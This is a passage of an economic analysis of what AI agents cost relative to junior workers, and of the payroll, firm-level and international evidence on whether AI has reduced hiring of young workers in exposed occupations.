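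Checking also sets a minimum success rate for an agent to save money. If a review takes a fifth as long as the work, and the reviewer and worker earn the same, an agent must succeed at least a fifth of the time. Below that rate, the reviews needed to get one successful task cost more than paying a person to do it, even if computing is free. The minimum can be higher for junior work because the reviewer usually earns more than the junior. In the example, 20 minutes of the manager's time costs as much as 50 minutes of the junior's.

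However, the back-of-envelope models omit the cost of checking the human's work, which is unrealistic for a new employee. Someone has to review the reconciliation the firm accepts, whether a person or the agent did it, so only the reviews of failed attempts are an extra cost of using the agent. In the example, those reviews account for $39 of the $116.

The models' most dramatic results are for long tasks. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of five hours and its success rate follows a Weibull curve, it succeeds at a 40-hour task about 5% of the time. It would need nearly 20 attempts per success, at a total cost of about $37,000, roughly six times the $6,000 a person would cost. A sensible firm would stop sooner. If it hired the person after one failed attempt, its average cost would be about $7,600, so wrongly choosing the agent would add about a quarter to the cost of the task.

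Longer horizons have also lowered the estimated cost. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, as METR's November measurements suggest, the 40-hour task costs about $3,800 under the same cost model, less than two-thirds of the human price. The horizon could be much shorter on a firm's own, less tidy work. Still, anyone who used these cost models in February to argue that week-long tasks were far too expensive for agents would now have to assume a much shorter horizon than METR's.

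The models are probably right that checking costs more than computing for most delegated office work, though the exact share they assign to each is a guess. Firms may respond by checking less, as the software company that He and colleagues studied did when its programmers doubled their output. Checking less cuts the visible cost immediately, but the cost of missed errors may not appear in the accounts for months, and may then appear in another department's budget.

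### Spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's research staff use far more computing than these examples assume. According to The Rundown AI, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent computing a day in October 2026, at the list prices outside customers pay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top of the range at $23,000 a day. In mid-August, OpenAI had reported a median of just over $600 a day and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile. The median therefore quadrupled in about two months, which matches the pace in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

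The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, or about $550,000 over a working year of 230 days. A junior on $40 an hour costs $320 for an eight-hour day, so the agents cost as much as seven or eight juniors. Before June, OpenAI's agents together ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work, and by October the average was 5.7 per researcher.

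Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per agent workday, which is more than the junior costs. The true average is probably higher, because $2,400 is a median and a few heavy users raise the mean. This is consistent with the reanalysis's 3%, which measures the cost of an hour's worth of human work that an agent may finish in minutes. The $420 covers eight hours of running time, including failed attempts and work nobody uses.

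A frontier lab's spending is a poor guide to what an accounts department would pay. OpenAI values its usage at list prices, but Mink, also writing for The Rundown AI, points out that these don't show what it pays to run its own models. The computing still isn't free, since OpenAI could sell the same capacity to customers. OpenAI's researchers are also expensive and scarce, and a small improvement they find can benefit every user of the next model. Spending thousands of dollars a day to speed them up could easily be worthwhile, even if many of the agents' attempts fail.

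OpenAI's staff get new models early and have large budgets for experimenting with them. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that Codex use was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. Most firms would have to pay for computing from an ordinary budget and teach managers how to delegate to agents and check their work.

The biggest difference between a research lab and a finance department may be how much work there is to do. A lab can nearly always think of another experiment, so cheaper agents give it a reason to run more experiments. A finance department has only so many invoices to match, so agents could replace most of the hours it used to give a junior employee, even if its spending on them stayed tiny by OpenAI's standards.

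## US payroll data on young workers

If employers were already replacing junior workers with AI, payroll records should show it, most of all for young people in jobs suited to AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this change in data from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026.

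### The sample and the ranking of occupations

The main sample covers only firms whose records ADP has for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It includes their full-time workers under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. Following the same firms prevents new ADP clients from being mistaken for a burst of hiring, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. Large firms, manufacturers and AI-exposed occupations are overrepresented compared with the US economy.

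The main measure of AI exposure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in a government catalogue of occupations and checked its ratings against people's. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts as half a task if that would require extra software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this measure to divide occupations into five groups. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, bookkeeping clerks, customer service representatives, paralegals, receptionists and software developers, and the least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides. Chief executives are also in the most exposed fifth, because the ratings measure how much a model could speed up the work, not whether an employer could do without the worker.

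The paper's six facts describe the period from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026:

1. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of the same age group in the other three. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
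3. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving.
5. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.
6. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

The first two facts are compatible because the age group is small. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample's employment in November 2022. The exposed jobs that disappeared from this age group amount to about half a percent of all jobs in the sample, too few to stand out in the total.

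### What the 19% measures

Take 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022. By June 2026 there were about 89. Employment of the same age group in the less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%, so at that rate there would have been 110:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, which is 19% below 1

Employment in these jobs therefore fell by 11%, not 19%. Nearly half of the shortfall of 21 workers is growth that did not happen.

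People can also move between the two groups of occupations, which changes employment in both. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample, 57 began in exposed occupations. If one of them had become a home health aide instead of an accounts clerk, exposed employment would be 1.8% lower and other employment 2.3% higher, a gap of 4% with nobody out of work. Exposed jobs actually fell by about six for every 100 young workers and other jobs rose by about four, so the age group's total employment fell by only 2%. The gap measures how far employment in the two groups has diverged, but it overstates how many young people have lost a job or failed to find one.

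Earlier versions of the paper reported 13%, with data to July 2025, and 16%, with data to September, but calculated these figures differently from the 19%. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* used a regression that compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth inside the same firm, so a hiring freeze that applies equally to all of a firm's departments does not affect the comparison. The 19% has no such adjustment and compares two fifths with the other three, so the three figures do not form a trend. By the newer method, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

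The earlier estimate of the decline has since weakened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles from workers' own job histories. When they apply the August 2025 version's sample restrictions to the new data, the relative decline is about 5% in the most exposed fifth, which is not statistically significant, and a statistically significant 12% or so in the second most exposed fifth. With looser restrictions, the declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are significant. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they accept that the results' sensitivity to these choices raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

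This is a loss because the comparison within firms was the best protection against explanations unrelated to AI. The larger decline is also now in the second most exposed fifth of occupations, which is odd. If AI were the main cause, the most exposed occupations should have the largest decline, unless the exposure ratings are too crude to separate the top two groups.

### Fewer hires rather than more departures

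To find the source of the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate hiring and departure rates by dividing the number of people who joined or left firms over twelve months by the headcount at the start. Both rates have fallen since 2022 for all age groups. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so the gap comes from differences in hiring.

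Firms are therefore hiring fewer juniors, as Axios expected them to do first, and are not dismissing them in unusual numbers. But firms that are short of money or worried about a recession also stop hiring before they dismiss people, so this finding doesn't identify the cause.

The starting pay of young recruits shows no obvious relationship with AI exposure, although firms that wanted fewer juniors could have offered them less. Employers may be slow to change pay scales. ADP's base pay figures also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

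### Automating and complementary use

The most direct evidence about AI comes from records of how people use it. The Anthropic Economic Index draws on millions of conversations with Claude. Claude itself matches each conversation to a task in the catalogue of occupations and then sorts it by how the user worked with the model:

| Pattern | Counted as | Example with the March invoices |
|---|---|---|
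| Directive | Automating | "Reconcile these invoices and list the discrepancies" |
| Feedback loop | Automating | The user pastes in each error message from a spreadsheet until Claude has fixed it |
| Task iteration | Complementary | The user and Claude redraft a letter to a supplier together |
| Learning | Complementary | "Why would freight appear on a separate bill?" |
| Validation | Complementary | "Here is my reconciliation. Did I miss anything?" |

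Claude can also answer "none of the above". An occupation's automation score is the share of its conversations in the first two rows, and its complementarity score is the share in the other three.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran a regression with both scores and overall Claude use. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in the automation score. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with about 2 points more growth. These results are based on usage data released in March 2025. Data from three later releases, up to April 2026, gave similar results.

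Interest rates and remote work do not easily explain this pattern, since neither is obviously connected to whether people ask Claude to do a task or to help with it. However, the index records what Claude's users do, not what employers do. A student who has Claude complete a bookkeeping exercise could raise the automation score for bookkeepers. The index also counts feedback loops as automation, which is doubtful because the user takes part throughout. Finally, people may tend to automate tasks with Claude in the same routine occupations where firms are cutting junior hiring for other reasons, such as outsourcing.

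Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. For example, a new clerk can read the firm's rule about discrepancies below £50, but needs experience to sense that a supplier's invoice looks wrong. New employees have more codified than tacit knowledge, so AI would affect them more.

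To test this, they had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate ADP's 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result remains statistically significant after they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

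They describe the tasks AI may be taking over as "checkable" and "process-intensive", which sounds like work suited to RLVR. But a language model gets most of its codified knowledge from pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. This explanation, if it is right, fits the chatbots of 2023 as well as the agents of 2026.

### Rival explanations and the authors' answers

AI-exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure. To see how much these differences matter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other occupational characteristics. These estimates use a smaller set of firms with records back to January 2018.

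| Adjusted for | Growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Over-hiring by technology firms, which expanded rapidly during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, probably doesn't explain the gap. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it by only about a seventh. These results also make it unlikely that the gap is due to a 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development, which made hiring programmers more expensive.

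**Remote work.** Juniors may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which would make them less worth hiring. Adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only slightly, and young workers exposed to AI also fell behind in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which used online professional profiles and job advertisements, concluded instead that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated its analysis as closely as they could on the ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. The result therefore seems to depend on the data, and neither dataset is clearly better.

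Adjusting for degrees halves the gap. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, it removes more than two-thirds, and the remainder is not statistically significant. Perhaps the pandemic harmed students' education, or demand for graduates fell for reasons other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect graduates more because degrees teach the codified knowledge that AI reproduces, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They also find that exposed young workers fell behind in occupations with few graduates, which disrupted degrees can't explain. They consider a gap of 9 to 18 points plausible.

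The data can't narrow that range much. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so there are few similar occupations to compare. With all three adjustments, the 95% confidence interval runs from a relative decline of about 19 points to a rise of about 3.

**Trends before ChatGPT.** During the pandemic, young people's employment held up better in exposed occupations, many of which they could do from home. The most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of that fall only returned exposed occupations to their 2018–19 position, which they reached by November 2022. A return to normal should have stopped there, but the fall continued for more than three years.

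That is a good reason to look for a lasting cause, but the speed of the fall gives less support to AI as that cause. Exposed occupations lost 13 points in the 29 months before ChatGPT's release and 17 in the 43 months after, or roughly 5 points a year in both periods. Different causes could have produced the two falls, but on average the decline did not speed up after the release.

**National surveys.** The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth grew only 2.2 points less than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ADP data the difference over those years was 13.2 points. (The monthly government survey is too small to help, since it includes only 23 to 48 software developers in this age group each month.)

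The two sources agree much more closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. They disagree mainly about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's responses explain part of this difference. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for all young Americans, but the survey also shows a large gap in the industries that employ many junior office workers.

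Government employment records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that in the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of reduced hiring. The records don't include occupations, so they don't show which of a bank's young employees are junior analysts.

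### The critique from two Google economists

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) is the strongest outside critique. Both writers work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in reassuring people about jobs, but others can check their evidence. They analysed 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure ratings. Advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and then fell sharply. The Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates in March 2022, at its fastest pace in forty years.

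Nearly half of the decline then recorded among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet find it implausible that firms across the country had redesigned their work around a chatbot within about six months. OpenAI didn't let firms build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and it released the business version of ChatGPT in August. At the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Employees may have adopted AI sooner than their employers, though. In a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 46% of respondents were using language models at work by mid-2025.

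A hiring freeze that treats all ages alike can look in payroll data as if it targeted the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and all its employers stop hiring for a year without dismissing anybody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group loses a quarter of its members. The 26–30 group loses its 30-year-olds but gains the former 25-year-olds, so it stays the same size.

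This weakens the comparison with older workers, which otherwise looks like strong evidence that AI affects juniors in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that people age out of the group at about the same rate as before, and that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers below the level that would have kept the group's size steady. They also find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where young workers' dependence on new hiring differs less between exposed and unexposed occupations. So ageing alone can't explain the gap, but a steeper hiring slowdown in exposed occupations still could.

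Iscenko and Curto Millet also report that advertisements for junior posts in exposed occupations fell no faster than those for senior posts, and stopped falling sooner. If AI were replacing juniors, junior advertisements should have fallen more. This is probably the best evidence against an AI explanation up to August 2025. However, advertisements can be a poor guide to hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that in early 2020 advertisements fell more in exposed occupations than in others, but the ADP records show that hiring in exposed occupations fell less.

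The interest-rate explanation has mixed support. Using estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations exposed to AI tend to respond less. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little AI exposure. Adjusting for interest rates therefore left the gap almost unchanged. But the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so they may miss what happened to software and finance in 2022. Tucker calculates that interest-rate changes through 2023 could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring.

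The two sides now disagree less about when the decline began. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a note published in February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they control for each firm's overall hiring. They accepted that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier fall. Even the 2024 date is uncertain, because it comes from the within-firm regression, whose results later weakened.

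### Whether the timing fits reinforcement learning

Most of the gap appeared before models trained with RLVR could do junior work, which is too early to support the claim about RLVR. AI companies began using the method heavily in late 2024, and by July 2025 the gap was already 15%, nearly four-fifths of its present size. Even in early 2026, agents usually failed the tasks that Epoch AI and OpenAI gave them to do alone, so they can't have been replacing juniors across the economy in summer 2025.

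In the comparison with the American Community Survey, the gap in the ADP data between the most and least exposed fifths averaged about 13 points in 2024. By mid-2026 it was about 20 points. Nearly two-thirds of the mid-2026 gap was therefore already present in 2024, although OpenAI did not release o1 until September of that year.

The gap also did not widen faster as agents improved. It grew by 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025 (5.6 points a year) and by 4 points in the next 11 months (4.4 a year). The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the true increase since July 2025 could be from 3 to 5 points, but even 5 would mean no acceleration.

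The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 update is harder to interpret. It gives yearly changes for workers aged 22 to 25:

| | Yearly average since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Employment in the most exposed jobs has been shrinking faster, as one would expect if AI agents had begun to affect employment. But growth in the least exposed jobs has slowed even more, especially for women, so the gap between the two groups has widened more slowly than before. This looks more like a general weakening of the job market for young people than a new effect of AI, although the least exposed fifth is small and its figures may be erratic.

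Earlier AI could explain part of the gap without agents. A chatbot that helps an experienced accountant finish a report sooner reduces the need for a junior, even if nobody would trust it to do the report alone. Even the early assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's customer-support study made workers more productive. If so, employers can cut entry-level hiring before any model meets the junior standard, and the claim's conclusion would be partly right for a different reason. This explanation fits a decline that begins in 2024 much better than one that begins in 2022.

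Employers may also have acted on what they expected AI to do. Firms hire trainees partly for the work they will do later, so managers who believe that software will do the job in three years have a reason not to hire a trainee now, even if the software can't do the job yet. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs in May 2025 may have encouraged such beliefs. Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* distinguishes employers who stop hiring because they are uncertain about AI from those who replace young workers' tasks with it. The first group would presumably start hiring again if agents disappointed them. Payroll data can't separate the two groups, because in both cases the data show only that fewer juniors were hired.

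Causes unrelated to AI probably account for much of the fall in 2022 and 2023, when interest rates were rising and firms were reversing their pandemic hiring. They are a less convincing explanation for the period since, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and began to fall. Disrupted education and remote work could have longer-lasting effects. Erik Brynjolfsson said of the decline, "Whatever it is, it's not going away," but was careful not to name a cause (Fortune, 2026).

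Ranking occupations by how easily a program can check their work, as well as by general exposure, would help show whether reinforcement learning is starting to reduce junior hiring. Bookkeeping and public relations are both in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits bookkeeping far better. If it is reducing junior hiring, employment of young bookkeepers should now be falling relative to that of young public relations specialists, and the gap should have grown since late 2024. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if general-purpose chatbots or high interest rates were the cause.

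The payroll data may also be too early to show what agents can do. Many firms decide how many graduates to hire months before the graduates start, so a manager impressed by an agent in spring 2026 may not have changed the number of graduates starting by June. The figures for autumn 2026 and the following year will be a better test.

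## Evidence from firms and from other countries

The payroll data compare occupations that AI could affect with occupations that it mostly couldn't, but these also differ in many other ways. Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't seems like a more direct test, because if AI is replacing juniors, junior hiring should fall most at the firms that use it. Researchers have made this comparison in several countries, and they disagree about both the direction and the size of the effect.

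### American firms that recruit people to install AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) reports the largest fall. Its data come from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The May 2026 version follows 281,111 US firms from 2015 to March 2025.

No register records which firms use AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger searched 199 million job advertisements for signs of it. About 603,000 contained terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". A language model classified about 132,000 of these as seeking a "GenAI integrator", someone to build generative AI into a firm's work. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advertisement. Only 10,433 firms qualified, or 3.7% of the sample, but they are large and account for 16% of its employment.

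Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed parallel paths until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9% lower at adopters than if it had kept pace with non-adopters. The average adopter has 546 employees, about 41% of them junior, so the gap is roughly 20 jobs per firm. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. The junior decline came mainly from reduced hiring, since departures also fell.

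The fall was larger where AI could do more of the work. At adopters, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to less exposed ones between late 2022 and early 2025. Tasks that a language model could do also became rarer in adopters' job advertisements for juniors but not in those for seniors, although this result is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that firms were using AI to let juniors take on senior tasks.

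"Junior" here covers all the positions that Revelio's algorithm classes as entry-level or junior. These make up more than half of the workforce at the average non-adopter, and many of the people in them are not new to work.

The timing is a bigger problem. The main comparison treats a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it posted its first integrator advertisement in 2025. Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to non-adopters in the first quarter of 2023, when well under a tenth of the eventual adopters had posted one. At most of these firms, the decline therefore began before they adopted AI by the study's own measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed managers' expectations, and that managers stopped filling jobs they thought AI would soon do. They can't test this directly with their data.

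The study also tracks junior employment relative to the date of each firm's first integrator advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters, with no significant decline beforehand. This is better evidence that adoption matters, but it fits poorly with the expectations explanation. A firm that cut junior hiring in early 2023 because of what it expected, then adopted AI in 2024, should show a decline before adoption.

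### An opposite result from the same employment records

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that entry-level employment rises after firms adopt AI. They measured adoption by what 21,559 US firms paid for AI through Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and handles bills. Firms that spent the most increased their total employment by about 10% after adopting, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Light spenders saw no significant change. (Two of the authors work for Ramp and one for Revelio.)

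Both studies take their headcounts from Revelio, so a difference in employment data can't be why one found 9% fewer juniors and the other 12% more. The most likely reason is that they count different firms as adopters. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, reports in its 2026 overview *What is really happening to jobs?* that an unusually large share of Ramp's customers are technology firms. A fast-growing firm can also afford both AI and new staff, so its spending on AI may be a result of its growth.

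In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 European and American firms and tried to separate the effect of AI on a firm's success from the effect of success on AI adoption. In place of each European firm's own decision to adopt AI, they used the adoption rate among comparable American firms. A European firm's success can't influence that rate, although a boom in their shared industry could affect both. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% and did not reduce firms' employment. But the employment figures cover whole workforces, so a firm that replaced juniors with an equal number of seniors would show no change in employment.

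### Denmark

Denmark has the best records for this question. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, customer support specialists and software developers. Their latest survey, from late 2024, has answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours, up to December 2024.

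Early-career employment had fallen in several of the exposed occupations, much as it had in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots with workplaces that didn't, and found that young workers' share of employment had changed by about the same amount at both. This was also true where employers supplied their own chatbot and training as well.

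The estimates are precise enough to set a limit on what adoption could have done. At worst, encouraging chatbots lowered a workplace's early-career share by a third of a percentage point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, so the largest possible effect on the overall share is

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The share fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8%. Adoption could therefore account for at most a quarter of the fall, and the central estimate is close to zero. Total hours did not change noticeably either, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2%.

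The content of the work did change. At workplaces with active chatbot programmes, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of the technology, such as checking its output, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Chatbot users were also more likely than other workers to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support or clerical work, which don't require a particular qualification. This fits the finding that novices in some jobs gain most from an assistant, and suggests AI can help people into office work as well as keep them out.

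These findings count against the idea that chatbots caused the early fall in junior hiring by making experienced staff faster. If they had, the fall should have been larger where employers encouraged chatbot use. But the data end three months after OpenAI released o1, so they can't show what happens when a firm gives whole assignments to agents. They also can't show whether hiring froze at every firm in an occupation, including firms that didn't use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such a freeze as one possible cause of the decline.

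### Why adopters are a poor match for other firms

*AI and Labor Around the World* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) discusses what can go wrong in these comparisons. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise it, firms choose whether to adopt AI, researchers measure adoption badly, firms may react before they adopt, and adopters' decisions affect other firms.

The choice to adopt is far from random. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters differ from the other firms in nearly every respect that could affect junior hiring:

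| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Share of employees who are junior | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Firms in information or professional services | 52% | 22% |

*Who Adopts AI?* also found that larger firms with better digital infrastructure are more likely to adopt AI, and that adoption of generative AI in particular is associated with a university-educated workforce outside science and engineering. The reversal of pandemic hiring and the shift to remote work could have affected such firms most.

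Hosseini and Lichtinger partly address this by comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, and by allowing juniors and seniors separate trends in each industry. The fall is still about 9%. They also found no evidence that juniors at adopters had been unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. Any rival explanation therefore has to be something that hurt juniors but not seniors, mainly at adopters, from 2023 onwards. For example, a firm cutting costs might move junior work abroad while advertising for an AI integrator.

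Poor measurement usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. In Denmark, about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where the employer neither encouraged nor provided them, so many workers at "non-adopting" firms were using AI too. The definitions of adoption also pick out very different firms. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is common and costs little, but hiring somebody to build AI into the firm's work is a serious commitment that few firms had made. It is plausible that only the second reduced junior hiring, which may partly explain why the American and Danish results differ.

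Comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't can be biased in either direction if adoption also affects the other firms. Suppose two accounting firms employ 100 juniors each. The first adopts AI and hires nine fewer juniors, and the second hires those nine instead. The adopter now has 17% fewer juniors than the other firm (91 against 109), though the total is still 200. Now suppose the adopter instead uses AI to win clients from the other firm, and keeps its 100 juniors while the other firm cuts back to 90. AI adoption then appears to protect junior jobs, although it has eliminated ten.

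Comparing whole regions avoids some of this, because many workers and clients who move between firms stay in the same region. The firms in the ADP data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which ones adopted AI. Instead, they grouped US states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest. This is what one would expect if AI were responsible, but the states with the most Claude use may also have more technology firms and more remote work, so the comparison has some of the same weaknesses.

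### Unemployment and entry into exposed jobs

Unemployment figures do not so far show job losses on the scale Amodei warned of. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) ranked occupations by exposure to AI, measured partly by how much people use Claude for the work. Using the monthly US household survey, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. SIEPR, using a different ranking, reports that between 2022 and 2026 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

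Unemployment is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a first job, though. Surveys classify the unemployed by their last job, and a graduate who has never worked doesn't have one. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations. Since ChatGPT's release, that rate has averaged about 14% below its 2022 level. They found no similar fall among older workers.

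The 14% figure is only just statistically significant. Someone who tested four unrelated measures, none of which had really changed, would have a 19% chance of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. The household survey also includes few young people in any one occupation, so a modest change in method could remove the result. The figure would be weak evidence alone, but it is more believable because payroll data on far more workers also show reduced hiring of young people.

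### Britain, France and Canada

In *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, compares British firms by their exposure to AI rather than their adoption of it. A firm's exposure is the average exposure of its employees' occupations. According to PoliticsHome, employment at highly exposed firms fell by 4.5% relative to other firms between 2021 and 2025, and junior posts fell by 5.8%. These figures imply that senior posts fell as well, unless juniors made up more than three-quarters of the workforce. In the American studies, by contrast, experienced workers kept their jobs or gained.

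High- and low-exposure firms had similar trends until ChatGPT's release, then diverged, mainly in well-paid industries. Klein Teeselink doesn't regard the result as proof of automation. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink said it "could all just reflect uncertainty" among firms about whether they will need people in a few years.

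Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey have since analysed hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that advertisements for occupations with many exposed tasks fell by an average of 6.1% after ChatGPT's release. The two researchers argue that the effect also depends on which tasks AI can do. If AI takes over the hard parts of a job, more people can do what remains and pay tends to fall. If it takes over the easy parts, the job becomes harder, fewer people qualify and pay tends to rise. Junior office workers do many of the easy parts. An accounts department that uses an AI agent to match invoices may still advertise a vacancy, but for someone who can settle a dispute with a supplier, which rules out most trainees.

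The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, without a discernible fall in total headcount. The fall in permanent hiring is consistent with Klein Teeselink's point about uncertainty, because an employer who doubts that a job will exist in three years would be reluctant to offer a permanent contract, even with plenty of work for a junior today.

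Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A generally weak job market for young people could explain the decline, as with the most recent US figures. The finding doesn't rule out a smaller additional effect in exposed jobs.

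### What executives report

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, including an average cut in employment of about 0.7%.

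The 0.7% cut is small for a whole workforce but could be large for its youngest members. If firms made the entire cut by hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25, who were 7.4% of the ADP sample, that group would shrink by more than 9%.

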